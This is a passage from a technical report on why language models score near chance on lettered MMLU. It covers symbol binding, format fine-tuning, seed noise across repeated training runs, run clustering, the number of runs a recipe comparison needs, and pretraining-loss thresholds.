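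1. The researchers run a question with the correct option at A, and again with it at B. The model must answer both versions correctly.
2. They save the model's internal state from the second run at the last position of the prompt.
3. They repeat the first run but insert the saved state at one layer.
4. If the answer changes from A to B, the inserted state already carried the choice of letter.

In the instruction-tuned Olmo 7B, which has 32 layers, a single attention head at layer 24 changed the answer. In later layers, a few heads per layer raised the probability of the chosen letter further. Largely the same layers were involved for colours, HellaSwag and MMLU, although the model's accuracy on the three tests differed widely. The model seems to have one general mechanism for answering with letters, which would explain why a model without it fails on every subject at once.

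The mechanism also depends on familiar labels. When the researchers replaced the labels A to D with Q, Z, R and X, the middle layers still favoured A to D, and the model did not switch to the letters in the prompt until layer 29.

The researchers compared Olmo's checkpoints on the colour test to see how failing models differ. The weak checkpoints gave the four letters very similar scores. At 100,000 and 200,000 steps the correct letter was usually ahead by a small margin, and it got nearly all the probability only after much more training. On harder tests the margins were still small at the end of the run, even on questions the model got right. When the scores are this close, a small change in the parameters can change the answer, which probably contributes to checkpoint noise on lettered MMLU.

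This patching covered only the last position in the prompt, so it could not show whether the model had selected an option earlier. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, examined earlier positions in two instruction-tuned models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They used an even simpler colour test ("This object is white") and 2,365 elementary and middle-school science questions. On the science questions, they trained probes, which are simple linear classifiers that predict one fact from a model's internal state. One probe was trained to predict which of the four options was correct.

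The probe succeeded at the line break after the last option, before the prompt had asked for an answer. Wong and colleagues then reassigned the letters at random, kept the option texts in their original order, and applied the same probe without retraining it. At the line break, the probe still identified the position of the correct text but no longer the correct letter. Close to the answer, it identified the letter but not the position. They conclude that the models first choose an option by its content and later find its letter.

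A probe can detect information that the model never uses, so the researchers also patched the signals the probes found. They measured the effect on a scale where 0 means no change in the answer's score and 1 means the patch fully restored the original score. Patching the four-way signal had almost no effect at the line break but a strong effect at the opening bracket just before the answer letter. The model's choice can therefore be read early, but it seems to control the letter only just before the model answers.

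A second patching experiment showed that the two steps are not fully separate. It used a separate signal, found after each option, that represents whether the option is correct. Copying this signal between options that shared a letter had effects of 0.87 and 0.75 in Llama, depending on whether the researchers had moved the letters or the contents, and 0.45 and 0.38 in Qwen. Copying it between options that shared content had an effect near zero or below. So even the early judgement of an option is partly tied to its letter.

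Both models could already answer lettered questions, so the results describe a working mechanism. A base model that scores at chance might fail to choose the right answer, fail to link its choice to the letter, or both. The same probes could help distinguish these cases in early checkpoints, because a checkpoint that chose correctly but could not link its choice to the letter would pass the position test and fail the letter test.

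### Brief training on multiple-choice questions

If a model knows the material and is unfamiliar only with the question format, a little practice with the format should raise its score. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt tested this on 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2025). They fine-tuned each model, which means they continued its training on a small specialised dataset. The dataset contained about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks (30 million tokens), and each model trained on it three times.

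Before fine-tuning, all the Pythia models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, scored no better than chance on lettered MMLU. After fine-tuning, their scores rose with training compute along nearly the same trend as those of Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5, which had looked much stronger. Models from before November 2023 often started at chance and gained ten points or more. In a separate experiment with a single pass through the data, older models above a minimum size gained an estimated 8.6 points on average. Newer models gained little, probably because their developers had already put instructions or similar questions into the pretraining data.

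To locate the point at which models leave chance, the researchers fitted the curve

accuracy = 0.25 + α × max(0, log C − c)

where C is the pretraining compute, α is the slope and c is the logarithm of the threshold. They estimated compute in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic steps of training, as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. For the older models, the threshold moved as follows:

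| Fine-tuning questions | Threshold in FLOPs | 
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 × 10²² |
| 6,400 | 5.6 × 10²¹ |
| 16,000 | 1.1 × 10²¹ |
| 64,000 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ |

Fine-tuning on 64,000 questions lowered the threshold by a factor of 23, from about the compute of Pythia-6.9B to about that of Pythia-410M. After fine-tuning, a straight line in log C explained 95 percent of the variance in scores, up from 63 percent. Much of the flat stretch at 25 percent in the original curve therefore comes from how the questions are asked.

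Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues still found a sharp threshold when they kept the letters but replaced accuracy with the Brier score, which measures the error in the probabilities a model assigns to all the options. This result counts against the argument by some researchers that such thresholds appear because accuracy gives no credit for progress short of a correct answer.

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned partly trained checkpoints of OpenLLaMA, a family of open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. They ordered the checkpoints by pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, instead of by compute. The 3-billion-parameter checkpoints, saved after 42 billion to 1 trillion tokens, all scored near chance on MMLU when given five solved examples. Fine-tuning raised the better of these checkpoints above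 chance, and with more fine-tuning data, weaker ones rose above chance too.

The shift was regular enough to extrapolate. Snell and colleagues modelled the threshold loss as

E(D) = k × (log D)^a + C

where D is the number of fine-tuning examples and k, a and C are fitted constants. They then set D to the number of solved examples in an ordinary prompt, to predict where models would leave chance without fine-tuning. From the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints alone, they predicted a threshold loss of 1.855 on MMLU. The larger models showed the true value to be 1.814, within the 0.1 that the researchers had set as a successful prediction. The method also correctly predicted that a second OpenLLaMA series, with different training data, would leave chance earlier than the first. Checkpoints with indistinguishable MMLU scores therefore still differed in ways that mattered for later performance.

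Snell and colleagues also tried weaker interventions. Giving the model five solved examples instead of none did not move the threshold. Neither did prefix tuning, which trains a few artificial tokens at the start of the prompt and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. But rank-1 LoRA, which makes a very restricted change to the parameters, moved the threshold about as far as full fine-tuning. A better prompt is therefore unlikely to raise a checkpoint above chance, although the researchers note that prompts with hundreds of examples might do more.

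### Whether fine-tuning teaches more than the format

The fine-tuning in the 56-model study probably did not work mainly by teaching the models the answers, which would have made these results less meaningful. Three passes through 30 million tokens come to 90 million, or 0.03 percent of the 300 billion tokens on which the Pythia models trained, and the questions came from other benchmarks. After fine-tuning, the scores also followed pretraining compute closely, even though all the models had seen the same questions. However, this could also happen if models with more pretraining learn more from each new example.

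Better evidence comes from comparisons that involve no fine-tuning. At equal compute, newer models beat older ones by about 7 points on lettered MMLU, but in the cloze format the difference was below one point and not statistically significant. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the same on ARC, a set of school science questions, and on HellaSwag:

| Advantage of newer models, in points | ARC | HellaSwag |
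|---|---|---|
| Cloze format | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Lettered format | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| Lettered format after fine-tuning | 1.4 | 0.9 |

The questions are the same in every row. If newer models simply knew more, or had memorised the tests, they should also have done better in the cloze format.

Shortcuts are harder to rule out. Snell and colleagues found that fine-tuning raised the scores even of checkpoints below the threshold, which they attribute mostly to trivial patterns such as how often each answer is correct. On MMLU, a model that learns to answer D whenever it is unsure gains up to 2 points over guessing. The fine-tuned models could have learned this shortcut because MMLU has no proper training set, so Snell and colleagues trained them on its test questions and scored them on its validation questions. The two sets share subjects and sources, so some facts may also have carried over.

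Fine-tuning on other benchmarks avoids those problems but doesn't rule out all shortcuts. Gupta and colleagues point to earlier studies in which models beat chance when shown only the answer options. If writers of different tests give away answers in similar ways, a model could learn those cues from one test and use them on another. Scoring the fine-tuned models on MMLU's options alone would measure this effect.

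The rank-1 result fits the idea that the model needs only a small adjustment to use what it already knows, but learning a simple shortcut might take no more than that. Snell and colleagues leave open whether fine-tuning brings out an existing ability or speeds up a change that pretraining would have produced later. The cloze comparisons and the colour test both suggest that format is a major obstacle for models just below the usual threshold. The exact score after fine-tuning is a less reliable measure of what the model knew before.

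### Early checkpoints and small proxy models

The fitted thresholds can be used to predict roughly how proxy models will score. Training a model with 2 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, the size that Qian and colleagues used, takes about 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOPs. That is less than a tenth of the threshold without fine-tuning, so the model's lettered MMLU score should be near chance. It is about twice the threshold after fine-tuning on 64,000 questions, so fine-tuning should raise the score somewhat. But the curve comes from finished models, and a checkpoint from the middle of a longer run may not behave like a finished model with the same compute. In the OpenLLaMA experiments, checkpoints of different sizes with the same pretraining loss scored similarly, both before and after fine-tuning, which suggests that loss is a more reliable predictor for checkpoints.

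When still weaker models fail to improve, the cause is unclear. The 70-million and 160-million-parameter Pythia models fall below the lowest threshold in the table. They may know too little to answer MMLU questions, or they may be unable to learn the lettered format from 64,000 examples. The OpenLLaMA experiments on MMLU provide no evidence about the first part of pretraining, because their earliest checkpoint had already been trained on 42 billion tokens.

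Fine-tuning every checkpoint also takes a lot of compute and adds noise. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used about 10,000 GPU-hours on fine-tuning, for MMLU and a maths test together, and about 400 on evaluation. Snell and colleagues drew two random samples of questions at each reduced data size because the choice of sample affected the result. Their predicted MMLU threshold was off by 0.041 when they used both samples, 0.244 with only the first, and 0.073 with only the second. The colour test needs no training and only 420 prompts per checkpoint, so a developer can run it first to find out whether the model can answer with letters at all.

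## Training runs repeated with different random seeds

An evaluator can calculate a score's standard error, or count how often the model picks each answer letter, from a single trained model. Measuring how much the score depends on chance during training requires retraining the model from scratch with only the seed changed. Few groups have the compute to do this at a realistic size. In the most relevant experiment for MMLU, one run used 256 GPUs for about two and a half days, and the researchers did ten runs.

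### Ten runs of one 7-billion-parameter model

Madaan and colleagues trained ten models with the architecture of Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, on their own mixture of data. The runs shared all hyperparameters and read the same data in the same order, so only the random parameter values at the start differed. Each run lasted 210 billion tokens, with a checkpoint every 10 billion. The researchers scored all 210 checkpoints on 13 benchmarks, and on MMLU in both formats:

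| | Lettered MMLU | Cloze MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Mean final score (%) | 25.86 | 37.47 |
| Standard deviation between runs, average of 21 checkpoints | 0.57 | 0.22 |
| Standard deviation between runs, final checkpoint | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| 95% sampling margin, average of all checkpoints | ±0.72 | ±0.79 |
| Monotonicity | 0.09 | 0.95 |

Monotonicity measures how steadily a score rises during training. Madaan and colleagues calculate it as a Kendall rank correlation. They count the pairs of checkpoints from one run in which the later checkpoint scored higher, subtract the pairs in which it scored lower, and divide by the total number of pairs. A curve that always rises gets 1, one that always falls gets −1, and one without a trend gets about 0. A run with 21 checkpoints has 210 pairs. A value of 0.95 means that the later checkpoint scored higher in roughly 97 percent of them, and 0.09 means about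 55 percent. If the 21 scores were unrelated random numbers, monotonicity would fall between −0.31 and 0.31 in 95 percent of cases, so a single curve with a value of 0.09 shows no visible trend.

Both columns show the same models answering the same questions. The models improved almost without interruption in the cloze format, but a developer who watched only the lettered scores would have seen no apparent improvement over 210 billion tokens. This is consistent with the thresholds that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues estimated from older models. Each of these runs used about 9 × 10²¹ FLOPs, somewhat less than the 1.3 × 10²² at which lettered scores typically rose above chance.

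The lettered scores do not quite match uniform guessing, however. About 95 percent of the time, ten independent guessers would average within 0.23 points of 25 percent, but these models averaged 25.86 percent. Their scores also varied more than guessers' scores, which have a standard deviation of 0.37 points. A little knowledge could explain the higher average, but so could a shared tendency to answer D, since a model that always answers D scores 26.9 percent. If models trained with different seeds tended to choose different letters, that would explain the extra spread as well. Letter counts for each model would show whether such tendencies explain the scores, but Madaan and colleagues do not report them.

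### Seed noise and sampling error in the same units

Madaan and colleagues conclude that seed noise is generally well below the 95 percent confidence interval. If so, developers who know the seed noise could trust differences smaller than the sampling margin. But the paper's table compares the standard deviation for seed noise with the half-width of a 95 percent interval, which is 1.96 standard errors. The two are comparable only if the standard deviation is also multiplied by 1.96.

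After this conversion, lettered MMLU has a seed margin of 1.12 points and a sampling margin of 0.72, so seed noise is larger than sampling noise, contrary to the published conclusion. The conclusion holds for cloze MMLU, where the seed margin is 0.43 points and the sampling margin is 0.79. The conversion also reverses the order for Big-Bench Hard, MATH, Natural Questions and TriviaQA, but the model writes out its answers on those four, so lettered MMLU is the only multiple-choice test on which seed noise is larger.

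When models guess independently on each question, seed noise equals sampling error, because each answer is an independent random draw whether the model or the questions change. Adding the two would count the same randomness twice. Once models have learned something, seed noise can fall below sampling error, because the runs tend to get the same easy questions right and the same hard ones wrong. Seed noise can exceed sampling error when something shifts many answers together, such as a preference for one letter.

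A developer who compares one run of recipe A with one run of recipe B must allow for the seed noise in both. The 95 percent margin for the difference is 1.6 points in the lettered format and 0.6 in the cloze format. The calculation for two uniform guessers gave a lettered margin of only 1 point, which is too small for models like these. Even 1.6 may be too small, because all ten runs read their data in the same order, while models trained on two different datasets see different text at each step.

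Madaan and colleagues found that the spread between runs stayed fairly constant as scores rose on ARC-Challenge, GSM8K and HumanEval, which test science, maths and programming. They suggest that their estimates may therefore also apply to longer training. This assumption is reasonable for tests where scores climb gradually, but riskier for lettered MMLU, where scores can jump.

### Signal and noise after subtracting chance

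A metric based on the correct option's probability might detect learning sooner than accuracy does. Madaan and colleagues compared the two metrics by their signal-to-noise ratios, dividing the mean of the ten final scores by the standard deviation between runs. The probability metric had the higher ratio on every benchmark. On lettered MMLU, its ratio was 348, compared with 52 for accuracy.

But 52 is a strangely high ratio for models that barely beat guessing. The formula counts the whole score as signal, including the 25 points that guessing would earn. By the same formula, a group of uniform guessers would get a ratio of about 68, better than the trained models. Subtracting chance from the mean before dividing avoids this. The last column below is a calculation from the published table, not a result that Madaan and colleagues report:

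| Format and metric | Mean | Published ratio | Ratio after subtracting chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lettered, accuracy | 25.86% | 52 | 1.7 |
| Lettered, probability | 0.2511 | 348 | 1.5 |
| Cloze, accuracy | 37.47% | 303 | 101 |
| Cloze, probability | 0.2698 | 678 | 50 |

Switching from letters to answer texts (the cloze format) multiplies the corrected ratio by almost 60 for accuracy and by more than 30 for probability. Switching from accuracy to probability makes little difference in the lettered format and halves the ratio in the cloze format. The published advantage of the probability metric came mostly from its small standard deviation, but its distance from chance was also small. The corrected ratio favours accuracy in four of the table's eight multiple-choice rows and probability in the other four. Monotonicity on MMLU also depends more on the format than on the metric. Using probability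 instead of accuracy raises it from 0.09 to 0.15 in the lettered format and from 0.95 to 0.96 in the cloze format.

Subtracting 0.25 from the probability is correct only if the metric is the right option's share of the probability given to the four listed options, which this report calls choice-normalised probability. Madaan and colleagues give no formula, and their two descriptions of the metric conflict. The appendix refers to the probability mass of the predicted answer, while the caption to their MMLU plot refers to that of the correct answer. The caption fits the reported numbers better. The predicted answer is the option with the highest probability, so its share is never below a quarter, and it could average 0.2511 only if the model gave all four options nearly equal probability on almost every question. The averages on other tests are also just above one divided by the number of options,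 for example 0.517 on PIQA, which has two. This suggests that the researchers normalised over the listed options.

The corrected ratio measures only how clearly the models have risen above chance. All ten models trained on the same data, so a test could do well on this ratio and still be poor at telling a good dataset from a slightly better one.

Madaan and colleagues also tried two methods from human testing to reduce noise by selecting questions. The first removed up to a fifth of the questions, starting with those on which good and bad models did about equally well. This reduced the standard error slightly and made curves a little steadier, but it also shifted the scores. Questions that separated weak models well often failed to separate strong ones. The second method replaced each benchmark with 100 representative questions. On HellaSwag the standard deviation between runs rose from 0.21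 to 2.06 points, and on ARC-Challenge monotonicity fell from 0.88 to 0.64. Such subsets can estimate a finished model's score with less computation, but they are poorly suited to comparing training runs.

### Fifty runs of smaller models

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) repeated the training of five small Pythia models, with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Together with the original runs, this gave ten seeds at each size. The seed changed both the initial parameters and how documents were shuffled into batches, so these runs capture more of the randomness of training than the 7B runs do. Each PolyPythias run used about 300 billion tokens and has 154 public checkpoints.

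Van der Wal and colleagues did not test MMLU, but models of every size stayed at chance on four of the tests they did use, ARC-Challenge, LogiQA, WSC and WinoGrande. On the easier tests, larger models did better, and runs of the same size generally had similar accuracy but often gave different answers. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two models agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. On ARC-Easy and SciQ, two sets of science questions, kappa between runs settled at about 0.5. With four options, unrelated answers match about a quarter of the time, so a kappa of 0.5 means that two runs chose the same option on roughly five questions in eight.

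Agreement was highest early on, at about 0.7 after 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps, when accuracy had only begun to improve. Van der Wal and colleagues cite earlier findings that language models at this stage rely mainly on how common each word is. Two models that both prefer common words would choose the same options, right or wrong. High agreement between early checkpoints therefore does not show that the models know the answers, though it does make paired comparisons less noisy.

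Repeated runs also help identify real declines. At every size except the largest, accuracy fell between steps 10,000 and 100,000, with the biggest drops in the smallest models. Because the decline appeared in the median of ten runs and at several sizes, it is easier to distinguish from noise than a drop in a single run. It also matched earlier evidence that very small models lose accuracy late in training.

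Two of the fifty runs, both of models with 410 million parameters, had final accuracies more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. They were also the only two runs in which the training loss suddenly spiked. A developer with a single run per dataset could easily blame the dataset for a result like this, but a quick look at the loss curve would have raised suspicion in both cases.

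*Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) used the 410-million-parameter runs to measure seed noise for individual questions in a collection that includes MMLU. Variance was meaningfully higher on HellaSwag, PIQA and ARC-Challenge than on the other questions. Low variance is not necessarily an advantage at this size, because variance will also be low if none of the models has learned to answer and every run gives the correct letter a probability near 0.25.

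### Scores that fall into two clusters

Madaan and colleagues trained one larger model, with 13 billion parameters, on the same data mixture for much longer. Its lettered MMLU score jumped at around 800 billion tokens, in both accuracy and probability, and was higher than the cloze score from then on. Finished large models also score higher in the lettered format. Llama 3 70B, for example, scored 78.7 percent in the lettered format and 60.6 percent in the cloze format.

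Across about 70 models, scores in the two formats had a correlation of 0.92. Madaan and colleagues therefore recommend the cloze format for early experiments, as a less noisy measure that still predicts the later lettered score. The noise figures strongly support the claim that the cloze format is less noisy. The correlation is weaker evidence that it predicts lettered scores, because the models varied widely in size and quality. It does not establish that cloze scores can rank two similar datasets in the same order as later lettered scores.

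At 800 billion tokens, the 13B model had used about 6 × 10²² FLOPs, almost five times the threshold fitted to older models. Evidently, compute alone does not determine when the score jumps. With only one run, nobody can tell whether another seed would have jumped at 600 billion tokens or at a trillion. If the timing varies by seed, at some checkpoints a few runs of a recipe will have jumped while the rest still score at chance.

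Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, looked for this kind of split using far more runs than would be practical from scratch. They started with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a trained base model with half a billion parameters, and put random values in its last attention layer and in the output layer that turns its internal state into token probabilities. They then continued training the whole model on a mixture of news text and MMLU training questions. They repeated this 80 times for each mixture, with new random values each time.

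The results depended on the share of MMLU questions in the data:

- With 5 percent, most of the 80 models scored close to 0, because they did not produce answers in the required form.
- With 10 percent, the models split into two clusters, one near 0 and the other at 25 percent or above.
- With more than 20 percent, all 80 scored around or above 25 percent.

Size had a similar effect. With 10 percent MMLU questions, all 80 versions of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 scored around or above 25 percent.

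Models could score near 0 here because they got no credit unless they produced a valid answer. Comparing the probabilities of the answer letters always yields an answer, so it would probably have given the failed models about 25 percent. Many models in the upper cluster scored only slightly higher than that, so the two clusters might have been hard to tell apart.

Zhao and colleagues repeated the analysis with the negative log-likelihood on MMLU, a loss that changes smoothly with the model's probabilities, to check that the all-or-nothing scoring of accuracy had not created the clusters. The 80 models trained on 10 percent MMLU questions still formed separate clusters. Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a set of values departs from the best-fitting single-peaked distribution, rejected a single peak (p < 0.001). Models trained on 5 percent also formed clusters in this loss that were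 not visible in their accuracy. The ordinary training loss of the same models had one smooth peak, so a developer could not have recognised the failed runs from it. In the two stray Pythia runs, however, the training loss did show that something was wrong.

A mean with an error bar is a poor summary when some runs have jumped above chance and others have not. Suppose that at some checkpoint eight of ten runs score 25 percent and two have jumped to 35. The mean is 27 and the standard deviation about 4, but no run scores 27. If the share of runs that have jumped grows slowly across checkpoints, the mean rises smoothly even though each run's score jumps. Plotting all the runs, or reporting how many have risen above chance and what those runs score, is more informative.

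Clusters also make it harder to compare recipes. Suppose that by the end of a small training budget, recipe A has a 20 percent probability of leaving chance level and recipe B has a 50 percent probability. A developer who trains one model on each will correctly prefer B 40 percent of the time, prefer A 10 percent of the time, and see no real difference the other half of the time. The developer would need about 36 runs per recipe to detect the difference with 80 percent power.

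The 7B runs had not reached that stage. Ten scores with a mean of 25.86 and a standard deviation of 0.49 cannot include one above about 27.3, so none of the models had jumped. The mean and standard deviation therefore describe them well enough.

Partial reinitialisation only approximates early training. Most of the layers in Zhao and colleagues' models kept what they had learned in Qwen's original training, so the models had to recover a skill that the network once had, whereas a model early in training has to acquire it for the first time. MMLU questions also made up one in every ten or twenty of their training documents, far more than in a web-based mixture. News text and answer format may compete much more strongly under these conditions. The experiment shows that random starting values can decide whether a model learns to answer MMLU questions, but not how often this happens in normal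 runs or for how many billions of tokens the runs stay split.

Some support comes from small models that Zhao and colleagues trained from scratch. They trained 200 at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the models fell into a group that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed. As the models got larger, the share of successful runs rose gradually, while the most common score jumped. A researcher who trained one model per size could have seen either a smooth curve or a sudden leap, depending on the seeds. These are artificial tasks, but because the models were trained from scratch, the clusters cannot be left over from earlier training.

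### How many runs a comparison needs

When scores do not form clusters, the calculation for comparing two recipes resembles the one for the number of test questions:

runs per recipe = 2 × (z₁ + z₂)² × σ² / Δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation between runs of the same recipe and Δ is the true gap between the recipes. The constants z₁ and z₂ are again 1.96 and 0.84. With the average standard deviations from the ten 7B runs, the formula gives these numbers, rounded up:

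| True gap in points | Lettered MMLU (σ = 0.57) | Cloze MMLU (σ = 0.22) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 6 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 21 | 4 |
| 0.3 | 57 | 9 |

The advantage of the cloze format is larger than it appears in the table. Models trained on two different datasets may score a full point apart in the cloze format but no differently in the lettered format while both are still at chance there. In that case, there is no difference in the lettered format to detect, however many runs are done.

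The formula treats σ as known, but a few runs give only a rough estimate of it. With ten runs, the true value could plausibly be 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate, and with three runs, 0.5 to 6.3 times. Developers therefore get a better estimate from a larger set of similar runs than from three of their own. Some instead use the variation between checkpoints of a single run, which requires less compute.

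Three runs per recipe can prove little without an outside estimate of noise. If two recipes are equally good, there is a 1 in 10 chance that all three runs of either recipe will beat all three runs of the other. With four runs each, the chance is about 3 percent, and with five it is below 1 percent.

In *ReScraper*, Yu, Yan and colleagues (2026) made a comparison that passed this test. They built a small model that cleans web pages for use as training data, and compared its output with that of UltraX, an existing cleaning method. They trained a 400-million-parameter model five times on each dataset and measured its Core score, an average over 22 tests on which 0 means chance and 1 means perfect. The score averaged 0.1539 with their data and 0.1416 with UltraX's, with standard deviations of 0.0039 and 0.0036. The lowest score with their data, 0.1483, was higher than the highest with UltraX's,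 0.1455.

The gap was more than three times the seed noise, so even two runs per dataset would probably have been enough. But Yu and colleagues ran their other comparisons only once. At the same size, their dataset led its closest competitor, FineWeb's filtering rules, by 0.0069. If the noise was the same, the 95 percent margin for a difference between two single runs is about 0.010, so that lead could easily be due to chance. At 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters, the leads over the best competitor were about 0.012, which is just outside the margin if the noise is no greater at those sizes.

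The same set of runs can be conclusive on one test and useless on another. Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, studied a short warm-up phase in which a model learns to match brackets before it sees any ordinary text. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 21 billion tokens with three seeds, each time with and without the warm-up. These are the gains from the warm-up, in points:

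| Test | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 3.6 | 3.4 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| OpenBookQA | 1.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| BLiMP (grammar) | −0.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The HellaSwag gain is eight times its standard deviation and would have been obvious from any one seed. With the first seed alone, OpenBookQA appeared to improve by almost two points, a useful gain, but the other two seeds did not reproduce it. On the grammar test, even the direction of the effect depended on the seed. Yamaguchi and colleagues did not test MMLU, but a near-chance score on its lettered answers would belong with the last two rows, because its noise is large and any real gain is small.

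Seed noise can be much larger when training changes whether a model answers in the required form. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a trained 36-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason in Greek. After several weeks of comparing datasets and recipes, they repeated one configuration with three seeds, which scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 percent on a 1,000-question test. The best and worst runs differed by 7.7 points, more than the largest data or recipe effect they had been trying to interpret, which was 6.3 points.

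They describe training variation as roughly twice the sampling error. The ratio is about 2.5 when both are expressed as 95 percent margins, which are 8.6 points for training variation (from a standard deviation of 4.4) and 3.4 points for sampling. In the 7B runs, the same ratio is about 1.6 for lettered MMLU and only 0.5 for cloze. The Greek standard deviation is very uncertain because it comes from only three runs. Its 95 percent interval is 2.3 to 27.7 points, but even the lower end exceeds the sampling standard error of 1.7.

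The low score probably had a cause beyond ordinary variation between seeds. In that run, the model failed to produce the requested answer line on 41 percent of questions, compared with 10 and 3 percent in the others, and its score on logic questions fell by about 20 points. Kirouane and Petrocheilos suspect an occasional failure mode, much like the lower cluster in the Qwen2.5 experiment. If they are right, a formula based on a single standard deviation is only a rough guide. For 90 percent power, it gives about 11 runs per recipe to detect their largest effect and 40 to detect one of 3.2 points, both more than they had the resources to run.

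Noise this large can hide real effects as easily as it creates false ones. Models trained on carefully selected examples scored 69.5 percent, and those trained on randomly chosen ones scored 69.0. Kirouane and Petrocheilos conclude that selection does nothing, but their comparison could have missed a gain of several points. They did find one reliable effect on accuracy, a 6.9-point difference linked to a second phase of training. That difference is smaller than the gap between their best and worst seeds, and they could detect it only because they compared 15 separately trained models.

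## What released models show about scores and scale

Comparing existing models and checkpoints of many sizes takes far less compute than repeating training runs, and it addresses the separate question of what predicts when MMLU scores rise above 25 percent. The best-supported candidate is pretraining loss, the average negative log-probability that a model assigns to each next token of its training text.

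### A threshold in pretraining loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models from scratch for *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. The models shared an architecture, a tokenizer with a vocabulary of 65,000 tokens, and a corpus with four English tokens for every Chinese one. In the three longest runs, they trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 3, 3 and 2.5 trillion tokens respectively, saving a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens. They scored the checkpoints on 12 benchmarks, including MMLU with solved examples in the prompt.

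At all three sizes, MMLU accuracy stayed around 25 percent until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then climbed gradually. A loss of 2.2 (in natural logarithms) means the model typically gives the actual next token a probability of about 0.11. Checkpoints of different sizes with the same loss had about the same score. The number of exam questions a model has trained on probably does not determine when its accuracy rises above chance. A larger model reaches a given loss after training on less text, so if that number did determine it, the three sizes should have risen above chance at different losses.

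Another 28 models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, were trained on 33 to 500 billion tokens, and all scored close to chance on MMLU at the end of training. The largest run used about 9 × 10²¹ FLOPs, which is below the compute threshold that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fitted to older models, so the two results are consistent.

The flat stretch also weakens the overall correlation between loss and score. The rank correlation was −0.996 on HellaSwag, where scores improved from the start, but −0.804 on MMLU, where scores varied without a trend until loss fell below the threshold. Both correlations are negative because scores rise as loss falls.

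Scores on three other tests rose above chance at about the same loss: C-Eval, a Chinese exam similar to MMLU, and the English and Chinese versions of the maths test GSM8K. GSM8K has no lettered options, so trouble with letters cannot explain all four thresholds. Du and colleagues suggest that these tests are harder than RACE, a multiple-choice reading exam with a similar prompt, on which scores rose from the beginning. The RACE result counts against the symbol-binding explanation if scores there also depend on letters, because a model that cannot connect answers with letters should then fail on RACE too. But Olmo's checkpoints suggest that a model may learn symbol binding at different times on different tests.

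### Why other models have other thresholds

The number 2.2 applies to one corpus and one tokenizer, as Du and colleagues acknowledge. The tokenizer matters because the loss is an average per token. Suppose one tokenizer splits a 1,000-byte passage into 250 tokens and a model has a loss of 2.2 nats per token on it, or 550 nats in total. A model that predicts the passage equally well with a tokenizer that produces only 220 tokens has a loss of 2.5 nats per token. Dividing the total by bytes instead of tokens gives both models the same loss, 0.55 nats or 0.79 bits per byte.

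A model's average loss also depends on the text used to measure it. If a model has a loss of 2.3 on prose and 1.3 on code, the same model has a loss of 2.2 on a mixture with 10 percent code and 2.0 on one with 30 percent.

The OpenLLaMA models, for example, rose above chance on MMLU at a loss of about 1.81. The threshold also depends on the question format. Cloze scores start to rise long before lettered multiple-choice scores, so no single loss marks the point at which a model "can do MMLU".

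Du and colleagues checked their account on the original LLaMA models, using losses and scores read off the plots in the LLaMA paper. Models of different sizes mostly fell on one curve, but the plots covered six question-answering and commonsense tests, not MMLU. The results support a general link between loss and scores but don't test the threshold.

One remedy is to measure every model's loss on the same public text. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) show that the choice of text can change which training data looks better. They compared models trained on two web-based corpora, C4 and RedPajama. When loss was measured on C4, the two groups' HellaSwag scores followed the same curve. When it was measured on code, the C4 models appeared much better at any given loss. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, switching the text reversed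 which corpus looked better.

Differences in training data seem to be the main obstacle to a reusable loss threshold. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that loss tracks ability across changes in scale, hyperparameters, architecture and even tokenizer, as long as the training data stays the same. A developer who always trains on one dataset can therefore look for a threshold and reuse it, but can't rely on one when choosing between datasets.

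### From log-likelihood to accuracy

Loss falls smoothly as models grow, so something must happen between the model's probabilities and its test score. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, followed the calculation step by step. For a question with correct option c, the steps are:

1. The log-likelihood of the correct option, log P(c).
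2. The answer probability, P(c) = exp(log P(c)).
3. The choice-normalised probability, S(c) = P(c) / Σ P(i), summed over all the listed options i.
4. The Brier score, B = Σ (yᵢ − S(i))², where yᵢ is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. Lower is better.
5. Accuracy, which is 1 if S(c) is the largest share and 0 otherwise.

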